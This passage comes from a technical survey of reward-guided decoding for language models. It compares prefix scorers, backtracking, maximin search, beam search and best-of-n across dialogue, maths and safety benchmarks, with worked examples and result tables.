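ARGS and cascade reward sampling score unfinished text with an ordinary reward model, which is trained on comparisons between whole answers. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model can fit those comparisons as well as possible and still give arbitrary scores to unfinished text.

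The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the scores of the two finished answers. The three invented scorers below give the same scores to two finished answers to the pen question, so they all have the same loss, −ln(1/(1 + e^−3)) = 0.05.

| Text | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Twelve pens make four groups of three." | 1.5 | 0 | −3 |
| "Each pen costs £2." | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| The first opening, finished with "4 × £2 = £8." | 2 | 2 | 2 |
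| The second opening, finished with "12 × £2 = £24." | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With token re-weighting, scorer 1 steers the base model towards the right answer and scorer 3 steers it towards the wrong one. Scorer 2, which resembles Rashid and colleagues' example, gives every unfinished text a score of zero, so the program would sample from the unchanged base model until the last token.

Training allows the failure the theorem describes, but real scorers usually do better. A neural network processes the opening of an answer much as it processes a short answer, so its score often carries some information. For instance, GPT-4 rated ARGS answers as better than or equal to unguided ones in most comparisons. But high accuracy on whole answers doesn't guarantee that a scorer will work on unfinished ones.

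### Labels inherited from the ending

Rashid and colleagues fix this by training the scorer on fragments. They cut both answers in each comparison to the same length, for every possible length, and train the scorer to prefer the opening of the winning answer. Nobody has to judge fragments, which people find difficult. With unlimited data, the difference between two openings' scores gives the probability, in the preference data, that an answer with the first opening beats one with the second. On three text-generation datasets, this approach did better than ARGS and controlled decoding.

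Its weakness is that a good opening can inherit the label of a bad ending. In the work that introduced their faster scorer, Rashid and colleagues give a counter-example with three comparisons. Here is a version for the pen question:

- "Twelve pens make four groups of three. 4 × £2 = £8" beats "One pen costs about £0.67. 12 × £0.67 = £8.04".
- The £8.04 answer beats "Twelve pens make four groups of three. 4 × £3 = £12".
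- The £8.04 answer also beats "Twelve pens make four groups of three. 4 + £2 = £6".

The opening "Twelve pens make four groups of three" leads to the best answer, but it wins only one in three comparisons with "One pen costs about £0.67", so training scores it ln 2 ≈ 0.69 lower. Collecting more comparisons won't help if most answers with the better opening end badly.

Controlled decoding instead trains its scorer on continuation value, the average reward when the base model finishes the text. Rashid and colleagues object that an average can also steer decoding away from the best answer. In their example, one opening leads to a reward of 6 half the time and −6 half the time, so its value is 0. Another opening always leads to 4. The scorer ranks the second opening higher, although only the first can reach 6.

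Whether this is a fault depends on what the program does next. If it finishes the chosen opening once, a guaranteed 4 is better than an average of 0. If it finishes the opening three times and keeps the best result, that result averages 4.5 for the first opening, which makes it the better choice.

The faster scorer learns to predict the reward of the best possible completion. Its training target for an opening is the highest score among the openings that extend it by one token. This suits a search that can find the best completion, but it overvalues an opening if the base model almost never writes its only good ending. Taking the highest of many noisy predictions also biases the target upwards.

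### How accurate prefix scorers are

Mudgal and colleagues tested their two prefix scorers on 1,500 pairs of responses that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the share of pairs on which each scorer agreed with the human choice. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Scorer | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model for whole answers | 0.804 | 0.709 |
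| CD-FUDGE prefix scorer | 0.632 | 0.629 |
| CD-Q prefix scorer | 0.624 | 0.631 |

All of these figures are for complete responses, so they don't measure accuracy on fragments. Mudgal and colleagues used the test as a basic check. A reliable prefix scorer should pass it, but passing doesn't prove that a scorer is reliable. They thought noisy training data probably caused the lower accuracy. The prefix scorers learned from the reward model's scores rather than directly from human choices, so they could copy its mistakes as well as make their own.

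Process reward models also tend to score partial solutions too highly. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, had language models finish each partial solution many times and compared the share of correct answers with the process reward model's score. Both reward models they examined often overestimated the chance of success. The errors were worst with weaker base models and on problems from AIME, where some partial solutions had scores near 1 but almost never led to a correct answer.

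Part of the reason is that a process reward model's input doesn't identify the base model that will finish the answer. A weak model might fail on an opening that a strong model completes correctly nine times in ten.

Overestimated scores don't change which openings beam search keeps, as long as the ranking stays the same. They do cause errors when a program applies a fixed cut-off or uses the score to decide how many samples to draw. For example, if the scorer predicts a success rate of 50%, five samples should give a 97% chance of at least one correct answer. If the true rate is 10%, the chance is only 41%.

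To correct the scores, Park and colleagues retrained only the process reward model's output layer on the measured success rates. The new layer predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so a program can use the lowest as a conservative estimate. This reduced the calibration error, but the corrected scores depend on the base model that finished the partial solutions.

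### How errors build up over a long answer

Even an accurate scorer can fail if it has to be right many times in a row. If a search keeps one unfinished text at a time and has a 98% chance of keeping a viable one at each step, its text will still be viable after 50 steps only 36% of the time. Joo and Klabjan prove more generally that the chance of still having a viable text is at most a product with one factor per step. Sampling more candidates at each step makes it more likely that one is viable, but also adds non-viable candidates that might get misleadingly high scores.

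Scoring errors can cause problems even when they don't remove good answers. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model that writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a task that forbids *c*. A perfect prefix scorer would make *a* and *b* equally common. If the scorer instead overrates every text ending in *a* by 10%, token re-weighting chooses *a* with probability 1.1/2.1 = 52.4%.

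Over 100 letters, this adds an average of only 2.4 extra a's, too few to notice in one answer. Over 10,000 letters it adds 238, and the outputs hardly overlap with the intended distribution, in which the number of a's is rarely more than 100 away from half. The error would matter to a user who wanted a representative sample, but not to one who needed just one valid answer, because every output still satisfies the rule.

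In their second example, the scorer reacts one token late, so all candidates for the next token get the same score and token re-weighting has no effect. The score does show whether the previous token was a good choice, but the program can no longer change that token.

### Backtracking with VGB

VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking, is Rohatgi and colleagues' solution. It allows the program to delete text as well as add it. A step can be one token or a longer block, and the procedure is:

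1. Start with an empty answer.
2. In each round, do nothing with probability one half. (The proof needs these pauses.)
3. Otherwise, give each possible next step a weight equal to its base probability times the score of the text with that step added. Give deletion of the last step a weight equal to the score of the current text.
4. Choose one of these moves at random, in proportion to the weights.
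5. After a set number of rounds, return the text if it is a finished answer, or start again if it isn't.

Suppose the scorer gives "Each pen costs £2" a score of 0.50 but gives every continuation 0.10. The continuations have a combined weight of 0.10 and deletion has a weight of 0.50, so when the program moves, it deletes the sentence 83% of the time. If the continuations averaged 0.50, it would delete the sentence half the time. So even with perfect scores, the program moves back and forth, which makes it slow.

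In the long run, the scores of unfinished text don't affect which finished answers the program returns. To see why, multiply the weight of each move by the base model's probability of the text where the move starts. Adding a step and deleting it again now have the same weight:

probability of the longer text × score of the longer text

The program therefore settles into making the two moves equally often. The only move from a finished answer is deletion, so each finished answer appears in proportion to its base probability times its own score. Errors in the earlier scores affect only how long the program takes to settle.

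Rohatgi and colleagues prove a limit on that time. Let H be the number of steps in an answer, and suppose every score for an opening is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. The number of rounds needed grows roughly as

H² × (1 + ε)⁴

If restarts are counted, the total number of rounds grows as H³, where H is the number of steps in the answer. A known modification reduces this to H². Even then, an answer with 200 steps takes 100 times as many rounds as one with 20. Resampling whole answers can be far slower, because the number of attempts can grow exponentially with H.

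The guarantee requires exact scores for finished answers. With a learned verifier, VGB would return answers in proportion to the verifier's scores, including any scored too high by mistake. Backtracking therefore doesn't prevent over-optimisation of the final score. The guarantee also fails if the scorer gives zero to an opening that could succeed, since zero isn't within any factor of the true value.

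A second theorem requires the scores to be accurate only on average and allows errors on finished answers, but its guarantee is much weaker. With 20 steps and average errors of up to a factor of two, it guarantees that all but 10% of the intended output is at most 38,400 times less likely than it should be. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest combining this version with best-of-n.

The VGB experiments tested rules and formats rather than mathematical reasoning. On the letter task with a trained scorer, VGB stayed closer to the intended distribution than token re-weighting did, and its advantage grew with length. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the intended spread of lengths better than token re-weighting, with an error of 70 compared with 92. The two methods were about equal on the types of object in the tests and the number of distinct tests. Most of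 these gains required extra computation. To save time, the experimenters stopped each run at its first finished answer. The proof doesn't cover this early stopping.

### How far each method moves the output

The harder a method selects, the more it depends on the scorer. KL divergence allows a rough comparison between methods, but two methods with the same divergence can do different amounts of harm.

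A threshold filter's divergence, ln(1/a), depends only on the share a of completions it accepts. An acceptance rate of 45% gives 0.80 nats, about the same as best-of-5. Allowing more attempts raises the chance of finding an acceptable completion but doesn't increase the divergence.

When acceptance rates differ between prompts, the overall rate only bounds the average divergence. Redwood's filter rejected about 25% of random completions and 50–60% of those proposed during resampling. The average divergence is therefore at least ln(1/0.75) = 0.29 nats, from the first rate, and at most ln(1/0.45) = 0.80 nats, taking the second rate as 55%.

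Beirami and colleagues show how to estimate the divergence from the number of attempts each prompt needed. If a prompt needed M attempts, the program records 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or 0 if the first attempt passed. A prompt whose third attempt passed contributes 1.5. The average of these values over many runs is an unbiased estimate of the divergence and doesn't require token probabilities.

The next table compares best-of-5 with two threshold filters on the last section's worked example, where 20% of completions are correct, 0.5% are wrong but score highest, and the rest are wrong and score lowest.

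| Method | Samples on average | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of beating a fresh sample | Correct answers | Misleading answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-5 | 5 | 0.81 | 83% | 66% | 2.5% |
| Filter that accepts the top 45% | 2.2 | 0.80 | 78% | 44% | 1.1% |
| Filter that accepts the top 20.5% | 4.9 | 1.58 | 90% | 98% | 2.4% |

Best-of-5 and the looser filter have almost the same divergence, but best-of-5 returns more correct answers and more than twice as many misleading ones. The stricter filter has twice the divergence of best-of-5 but returns no more misleading answers. It does so well because its cut-off falls exactly between the correct answers and the low-scoring wrong ones, and a developer could rarely arrange that.

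Beirami and colleagues found that, in general, best-of-n gets a higher proxy score than a threshold filter at the same divergence, but a lower score for the same number of samples. The chance of beating a fresh sample follows the same pattern.

Blockwise selection can move the output much further from the base model than best-of-n because it selects repeatedly. For K = 4 and a 256-token answer, the limit on its divergence is 5.1 nats with eight blocks and 20.4 nats with 32 blocks. Best-of-n would need almost two billion samples to reach the higher limit.

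In Beirami and colleagues' proof, the limit grows with the number of blocks in the returned answers, so a scorer that favours longer answers also raises the limit. These figures don't show that blockwise selection does as much harm as best-of-n with billions of samples, because best-of-n finds the rarest, highest-scoring whole answers, while blockwise selection makes many milder choices and may never produce them.

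### Wide beams with a noisy score

Beam search also selects repeatedly, and a wider beam gives a noisy scorer more wrong steps to overrate. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyse one selection step with n candidates, of which one is correct. The correct candidate's true quality is higher than the others' by Δ, and every score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The highest of the n − 1 wrong scores then exceeds the wrong candidates' true quality by about

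σ√(2 ln(n − 1))

The correct candidate gets no such boost, because it has only one score. The boost equals its advantage Δ when the number of candidates reaches

n = 1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²))

In this version of beam search, each of k beams produces k continuations, so n = k². The largest recommended width depends heavily on the scorer's quality.

| Δ/σ | Largest recommended number of candidates | Largest recommended beam width |
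|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

The formula is conservative, as Dalal and colleagues acknowledge. With Δ/σ = 1 and 16 candidates, well beyond the recommended number, the correct candidate still gets the highest score 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. The model also allows only one correct candidate, however many the program samples. If the share of correct candidates stayed the same as n grew, normally distributed errors with equal variance would never make selection worse. The formula is therefore more useful for showing why scorer quality matters than for predicting where accuracy will fall.

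The experiments compared two scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One was perplexity, which is computed from the base model's own probabilities and so needs no extra training. It is low when the model gives a text high probability. The other was a process reward model. The table shows the results of widening the beam from one to four.

| Base model | Change with perplexity | Change with process reward model | Accuracy with process reward model |
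|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −3.9 points | +8.9 points | 42.3% to 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.4 points | +6.2 points | 59.2% to 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | within 0.1 points | +3.4 points | 71.7% to 75.1% |

Replacing perplexity with a process reward model turned losses into gains, with the same base models and search method. The gains are clearer than the losses, since Llama's 5.4-point fall with perplexity at width four is only about one and a half standard errors. Random errors may not explain the falls, because fluent but wrong steps can have low perplexity. The experiments stopped at width four, where one run on a single subject took about a week on one GPU, so they don't show at what width the process reward model's gains would end.

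### Maximin search

A wider beam protects a good opening from a few overrated ones only if the scorer's mistakes are different. When most of the beam consists of near-copies, one mistake can raise all of their scores and push out everything else. Joo and Klabjan's maximin search reduces this risk by penalising similar openings. From the candidates at each step, it keeps the set that maximises

sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities)

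The program calculates each similarity, a number from 0 to 1, using the process reward model's internal representations of the two openings. The second sum covers every ordered pair in the set, including each opening paired with itself. B sets the strength of the penalty, and B = 0 gives ordinary step-level beam search.

Say the program can keep two of three openings, with scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80. The first two are almost the same, with a similarity of 0.95, while the third has a similarity of 0.10 to the first. With B = 0.5, the totals are

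first and second: 1.78 − 0.5 × √(2 + 1.90) = 0.79

first and third: 1.70 − 0.5 × √(2 + 0.20) = 0.96

Ordinary beam search would keep the first two, but maximin search keeps the first and third.

If similar openings have similar scoring errors, the penalty is the largest total error that the chosen set could contain, for errors of a size set by B. Subtracting it from the set's total score gives the lowest total quality that the set could have, and the search maximises this minimum. The penalty is 2B for two identical openings, because their errors add up completely, and 1.41B for two unrelated ones.

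Joo and Klabjan tested the method on MATH-500 and other benchmarks. N is the number of answers that each method develops at once.

| Base model and N | Best-of-n | Step-level beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |

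With Phi-3.5-mini and N = 64, maximin search solved 19 more of the 500 problems than step-level beam search. It was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 combinations of model, benchmark and N, and added about 0.3% to the running time at N = 16. Joo and Klabjan report average relative gains of 17–35% over step-level search, but these averages depend heavily on AIME, which has only 30 problems a year. A rise from 8.9% to 16.7% on AIME is a relative gain of 88% but amounts to only two or three more problems solved.

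In tests on 100 MATH-500 problems, fixed values of B, which sets the strength of the penalty, from 0.03 to 1 gave accuracies between 71% and 78%. The standard version reached 79% by setting B separately for each problem and step, according to how much the step scores varied within an answer.

Maximin search was also less sensitive to random noise in the process reward model's scores. When the experimenters added noise with a standard deviation of 1, the accuracy of maximin search changed by 1.4% of its original value, while that of step-level beam search fell by 12.7%. However, they added the noise to each score independently, whereas the penalty addresses errors that similar openings share.

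## Experiments that compare the two directly

Researchers have compared best-of-n directly with filtering during decoding on dialogue, summaries, mathematics and safety, and the better method varies between experiments. Some experiments give both methods the same number of candidates, while others match the amount of computation or the KL divergence, and this choice can change which method does better.

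### Dialogue and summaries

Mudgal and colleagues compared blockwise selection with best-of-n on three tasks. They used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, to generate the answers and as the starting point for the prefix scorer. Best-of-n ranked finished answers by the reward itself, while blockwise selection used the prefix scorer's prediction of that reward. They plotted quality against KL divergence from the base model, so the plots compare the methods at equal divergence rather than at equal compute.

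On the first task, the reward was the logarithm of the answer's length. A program can measure length exactly, so there were no errors in the reward to over-optimise. Blockwise selection with K = 6 reached almost the same average length and KL divergence as best-of-50 while generating about an eighth as much text. This is consistent with the KL formulas, which give a limit of 2.9 nats both for three choices with K = 6 (3 × 0.96) and for best-of-50.

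Best-of-n did better on the other two tasks, where quality is harder to measure. For helpful and harmless dialogue, the reward came from a model trained on people's preferences, and a much larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged the selected answers against the base model's. Blockwise selection clearly improved on the base model but did not match best-of-n. The result was the same for summaries of Reddit posts. Best-of-n may have done better partly because the dialogue reward model it used agreed with people's choices more often than the prefix scorers did.

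Blockwise selection didn't always fall short of best-of-n on dialogue, however. It did about as well when Mudgal and colleagues switched to a larger base model, PaLM 2-XS, without changing the prefix scorer. The two methods also performed equally well with four candidates each when the base model had already undergone preference training.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. At each block, the method gives more weight to whichever objective the prefix scorer predicts will do worse, then keeps the candidate with the highest weighted score. When a block is the whole answer, the method becomes a form of best-of-n. The base model was Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and the rewards came from two small models built on GPT-2. The tests used 1,024 prompts,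 with answers of up to 256 tokens.

| Candidates | Block length | Limit on KL divergence (nats) | Reward on the worse objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 tokens | 2.9 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 16 tokens | 9.4 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 16 tokens | 27.7 | 1.27 |
| 4 | Whole answer | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| 16 | Whole answer | 3.0 | 0.80 |

Blockwise selection with four candidates per block earned a higher reward than best-of-16 and generated a quarter as much text, but it may also have moved three times as far from the base model. At nearly equal limits on KL divergence, best-of-16 scored 0.80 and blockwise selection with two candidates per block scored 0.68.

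This helps reconcile two seemingly conflicting findings about block length. Son and colleagues got better results on this task with 16-token blocks than with longer ones, while Mudgal and colleagues found that shorter blocks did worse. For a fixed number of candidates, shorter blocks raise the reward because they allow more choices and therefore stronger selection, but this advantage disappears at a fixed KL divergence.

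The difference was much smaller with GPT-4o as an independent judge. It rated each answer separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and an answer won if the lower of its two ratings was higher than the lower of the base model's two. Blockwise selection with 16 candidates won 59.1% of comparisons. Best-of-16 won between 51.1% and 58.5%, depending on which reward it used to rank the answers. The best version of each method did about equally well, since the gap between them is smaller than the sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points for 1,024 prompts.

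The closest comparison is between versions that gave the two objectives equal weight throughout. With 16 candidates, blockwise selection had a higher reward than best-of-n selection among whole answers (1.12 against 0.71), but their GPT-4o win rates were similar, at 57.6% and 57.0%. Best-of-n had an advantage in the GPT-4o test because it ranked answers with the original reward models, whereas the reward figures for both methods come from selection with the prefix scorer.

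Best-of-n was also faster for the same number of candidates. With 16, it took 1.0 seconds per 100 tokens on one GPU, compared with 3.28 seconds for blockwise selection.

### Mathematics

In mathematics, whether step-level beam search or best-of-n works better can depend on how hard the problem is for the base model and how many answers are generated. Snell and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a version of PaLM 2 on 500 problems from MATH. They gave both methods the same budget of up to 256 generated answers and chose the final answer by a vote weighted by the verifier's scores. The budget didn't include the verifier's computation.

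Beam search did much better than best-of-n with small budgets. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and with large budgets it often did worse. Lookahead search, which generates further steps before scoring the current one, generally did worst for the same budget.

Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often the base model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, beam search lost accuracy as the budget grew, but best-of-n did not. Beam search consistently beat best-of-n on the third and fourth groups, and neither method made much progress on the hardest.

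Their explanation is that the scorer already judges easy problems mostly correctly, so stronger selection mainly amplifies its mistakes. On harder problems, the base model rarely writes a full correct solution by itself, so guidance along the way helps. Consistent with this account of the easy problems, beam search sometimes returned solutions that ended in repetitive, uninformative steps or were only one or two steps long.

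Choosing a search method for each difficulty group nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-64 while using only 16 generations. That count excludes the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty.

A broader test in October 2025 found no advantage for filtering. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the process reward model released for it on 23 sets of problems. One of the methods tested was Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly picks a promising partial answer, finishes it, scores the result and uses the average scores to decide where to continue. The table gives average accuracy and how much text the base model wrote in total.

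| Method | Accuracy | Tokens written (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among 8 answers | 71.4% | 82 |
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 |
| Keep the best of 6 versions of each step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Keep the best of 20 versions of each step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search with 4 beams | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Coverage of 8 answers | 79.8% | 82 |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search generated 2.6 and 11 times as much text as best-of-8, respectively, but neither differed significantly from it in accuracy. Another form of filtering, which kept the best of six versions of each step, generated about a third less text than best-of-8 and was 1.1 points less accurate, a difference that was only just significant.

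The average slightly understates the performance of Monte Carlo tree search, because one benchmark accounts for its whole deficit. On MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and maths questions, it scored 31.7% against 74.0% for best-of-8. Without that benchmark, tree search averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%, so tree search is only 0.4 percentage points ahead despite using 11 times as much text.

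In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, Qu (February 2026) got a different result with a much weaker base model, Llama 3.2 1B. The experiment used 500 MATH problems and a process reward model trained on sampled continuations.

| Method | Accuracy | Reported verifier calls |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 30.6% | None |
| Best-of-64, with a score-weighted vote | 42.4% | 64 |
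| Majority vote among 64 answers | 44.6% | 64 |
| Beam search with 4 beams | 51.8% | 64 |
| Selective checking of steps | 55.2% | 44.8 |

Beam search beat best-of-n by 9.4 points, too large a gap to put down to chance with 500 problems. It is less clear whether the two methods used the same amount of compute. Qu lists 64 verifier calls even for majority voting, which uses no verifier, so the figure may be the number of generations. A beam search that developed 64 answers and scored every step would need several hundred verifier calls.

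The last row is Qu's own method. The base model writes each step as an operation with its arguments, and fixed rules reject steps that are malformed or contradict known constraints. A small learned model ranks the rest, and the verifier checks only the top few. In a version without the rules or the ranking, the verifier checked every candidate step and accuracy was 45.0%. The method used 30% fewer calls than the other methods according to the table, but 44% fewer according to the paper's abstract.

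### Repairing answers that start well

Filtering during decoding usually drops a weak answer along with any good steps in it. Pu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Regenerative Decoding*, tried to save those steps. Their method ranks a batch of candidates by score, keeps the top half and drops roughly the bottom 30%. For the candidates in between, it finds the first point where the score falls, keeps the text before that point and regenerates the rest at a higher temperature.

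They compared this method with best-of-n and speculative rejection on mathematics, science questions, questions that require several documents, and general instructions. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge the responses to general instructions and checked the other answers against known ones. Repairing answers roughly matched best-of-n with fewer generated tokens, and beat speculative rejection when the budget was small. With larger budgets, best-of-n could reach higher accuracy on mathematics and science.

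Counting only generated tokens understates the repair method's compute, because the method also calls the scorer several times. On MATH problems with Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the number of starting candidates from 10 to 100 raised accuracy from 54.4% to 64.0% and the scorer's share of the running time from 18% to 45%.

Pu and colleagues also prove that repair needs fewer samples than a threshold filter to find an acceptable answer. If a share p_H of answers is acceptable at once, a share p_M is worth repairing, and repair succeeds with probability ρ, the saving is

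samples without repair / samples with repair = 1 + ρ × p_M / p_H

In a test with ten candidates, they measured p_H = 0.525, p_M = 0.148 and ρ = 1, which gives 1.28. But the test counted any answer in the upper half of its batch as "acceptable", so the figure doesn't show that the program needs 1.28 times fewer samples to find a correct answer.

The best way to select repaired answers also depends on the scorer. On MATH, ranking each repaired answer against all the others worked best. On the science questions, where the scorer was noisier, comparing each repaired answer with its own earlier version worked better, with 32.4% correct against 29.7%. Those percentages are consistent with a test of 148 questions, in which case the difference would be four answers.

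### Safety

Best-of-n won most clearly in a test with harmful requests, under an attack designed to get past the base model's safety training. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3 8B as the base model and Llama Guard 3 1B as the scorer, and counted the operations of both models in trillions (TFLOP). At about 90 TFLOP per prompt, roughly 50% of answers were unsafe with best-of-n, 70% with beam search and 80% with Monte Carlo tree search.

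That comparison was small. Other rates from the same experiment, such as 78.1% and 56.2%, are consistent with a sample of 32 prompts, so a gap of 20 percentage points would be about six answers. Larger tests on two sets of harmful prompts gave every selection method the same compute budget and produced the same ranking. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
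|---|---|---|
| No selection | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-n | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Beam search with a one-call scorer | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Qiu and colleagues blame the number of scorer calls. Best-of-n scores each finished answer once, while these searches call the scorer separately for every continuation they consider, so even a scorer with an eighth of the base model's parameters takes up much of the compute budget. When they doubled the continuations per beam from two to four, unsafe answers fell from 78.1% to 56.2%, but computation rose from 122 to 320 TFLOP.

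Their solution was a scorer that rates every possible next token in one call, as Rashid and colleagues had done for summaries and dialogue. They trained it on 4 million Llama Guard scores, each for the text up to a given token. Beam search with this scorer considers only tokens that are likely under the base model and excludes any token that never appeared in the scorer's training data, because its score would be arbitrary. It also reuses cached results when several candidates share an opening.

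With these changes, beam search did better than best-of-n on both sets of prompts. It used around 60 TFLOP to reduce unsafe answers to about 40%, compared with 190 TFLOP for the strongest other method.

The answers in these tests were at most 32 tokens long. Best-of-n wastes few tokens by finishing a weak answer that short, so filtering could save little computation by stopping early. The tests also can't show whether an answer that starts safely becomes harmful later.

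### Why the results disagree

The choice of judge accounts for part of the disagreement on dialogue. Blockwise selection had its largest lead on the reward it was optimising, but that lead almost disappeared when GPT-4o judged the equal-weight comparison. Likewise, Mudgal and colleagues found that the methods performed equally well when the goal was length, which they could measure directly, but that best-of-n did better when a separate model judged helpfulness or summaries. The maths experiments all measured quality by whether the final answer was correct, so the choice of judge can't explain why Qu's results differ from those of Cinquin and colleagues.

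Scorer calls matter most when a search scores individual tokens, as in the safety tests. In the maths experiments, the search scores whole steps. With a cache, the scorer processes each token about once, whether it rates every step or only the finished answer, so counting its computation would change the comparison much less. Counting it would also make the disagreement harder to explain, because Cinquin and colleagues' tree searches showed no gain even when the scorer's computation was left out.

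In theory, long answers favour filtering because it has more chances to correct them partway through. None of these experiments varied length alone, but two results suggest that length isn't the main reason their findings differ. Mudgal and colleagues drew the prompts for their length and dialogue tests from the same collection of Reddit conversations, yet the two methods tied only in the length test. In the safety tests, the new scorer and search reversed the result even though the 32-token limit stayed the same.

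The length test provides more direct evidence that the accuracy of the prefix scorer matters. With the same task and search rule, blockwise selection matched best-of-n when it used the CD-Q scorer but did much worse with the noisier CD-FUDGE scorer.

Cinquin and colleagues also attribute their result to poor scores for unfinished answers. The correlation between the score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because even a perfect scorer can't predict exactly how the base model will continue. As further evidence, they report that sampling 20 versions of each step instead of 6 did not help, although coverage shows that the base model could generate more correct solutions than the scorer selected.

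Qu's result fits this explanation less well. The scorer was so poor at judging finished answers that a score-weighted vote did worse than a plain majority vote, yet beam search with the same scorer beat the majority vote by 7.2 points. A scorer that ranks finished answers badly may still steer a weak model away from bad steps.

Problem difficulty can explain most of the differences in mathematics. Qu's base model solved only 30.6% of problems in one attempt, so many of the problems were probably like the harder groups on which Snell and colleagues found that beam search did better. Cinquin and colleagues used a much stronger model, which left less room for guidance to help.

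Their results on AIME, the hardest competition in their tests, also lean this way. Of 60 problems from two years, best-of-8 solved 9, beam search 14 and Monte Carlo tree search 15. These counts are small and depend on how each method uses the step scores. Best-of-8 solved 12 when it multiplied the step scores instead of using the last one, and beam search solved 11 when it ranked steps by their latest score alone.

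Yu, Li and Wang's coverage results suggest the opposite. With 32 finished answers, beam search fell further behind independent sampling on harder MATH problems. However, they measured coverage rather than the accuracy of the returned answer, and they used MATH's difficulty labels. Snell and colleagues found those labels less useful for predicting the benefit of extra computation than the base model's success rate. None of the maths experiments compared beam search with best-of-n on base models of different strengths using the same scorer, which would be the most direct test of the explanation.

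The table summarises the comparisons.

| Study | Task | What was equal | Measure of quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mudgal and colleagues | Longer answers | KL divergence | Length | Blockwise selection with K = 6 level with best-of-50 |
| Mudgal and colleagues | Dialogue and summaries | KL divergence | PaLM 2-L | Best-of-n ahead in the main tests |
| Son and colleagues | Helpful and harmless dialogue | Prompts and maximum length | Optimised reward | Blockwise selection with K = 4 ahead of best-of-16 |
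| Son and colleagues | Helpful and harmless dialogue | 16 candidates | GPT-4o | Best versions about level |
| Snell and colleagues | MATH | Number of generations | Final answer | Beam search ahead on harder problems and small budgets, best-of-n on easy problems and often on large budgets |
| Cinquin and colleagues | 23 sets of maths problems | Base model and scorer, but not cost | Final answer | No significant gain from tree search, which usually wrote more text |
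| Qu | MATH | Reported budget of 64 | Final answer | Beam search ahead by 9.4 points |
| Pu and colleagues | Maths, science, questions over several documents, instructions | Compared by generated tokens | Known answers or GPT-4o-mini | Repair roughly level with best-of-n for fewer tokens |
| Qiu and colleagues | Safety, ordinary scorer | Total arithmetic | Share of unsafe answers | Best-of-n ahead |
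| Qiu and colleagues | Safety, one-call scorer | Total arithmetic | Share of unsafe answers | Beam search ahead |

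## Choosing n and limiting over-optimisation

The best n depends on the base model, the scorer and the prompts, so a developer has to measure it. One pool of labelled completions is enough to estimate true quality at every n up to the size of the pool. The developer can also use the same pool to tune methods that limit over-optimisation.

### Estimating quality at every n

The procedure has six steps:

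1. Collect prompts like those the system will receive, and set some aside for step 6.
2. Sample a large pool of completions for each prompt, using the temperature and prompt format of the finished system, and score them all.
3. Label the completions by a more trustworthy standard than the scorer, such as known answers, thorough tests or human ratings.
4. For each n, estimate the average label of the completions that best-of-n would return.
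5. Choose the smallest n at which the estimate is close to its best value. If quality rises and then falls, this n comes at or before the peak.
6. Check the choice on the prompts set aside.

Step 4 needs no new samples. Sort the pool of N completions from the highest score to the lowest, and imagine drawing every possible group of n. Best-of-n returns the completion at rank j if the group contains it and nothing ranked above it. The other n − 1 members must then come from the N − j completions below it, so

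P(rank j wins) = (N − j choose n − 1) / (N choose n)

Multiplying each probability by the completion's label and adding up the results gives an unbiased estimate for that prompt. Averaging these estimates over prompts gives the estimate for the system.

Suppose the pool for the pen question has five completions, with final answers of £6, £8, £8, £24 and £24 in order of score. The table shows how often each completion wins.

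| n | £6 | £8 | £8 | £24 | £24 | Estimated accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
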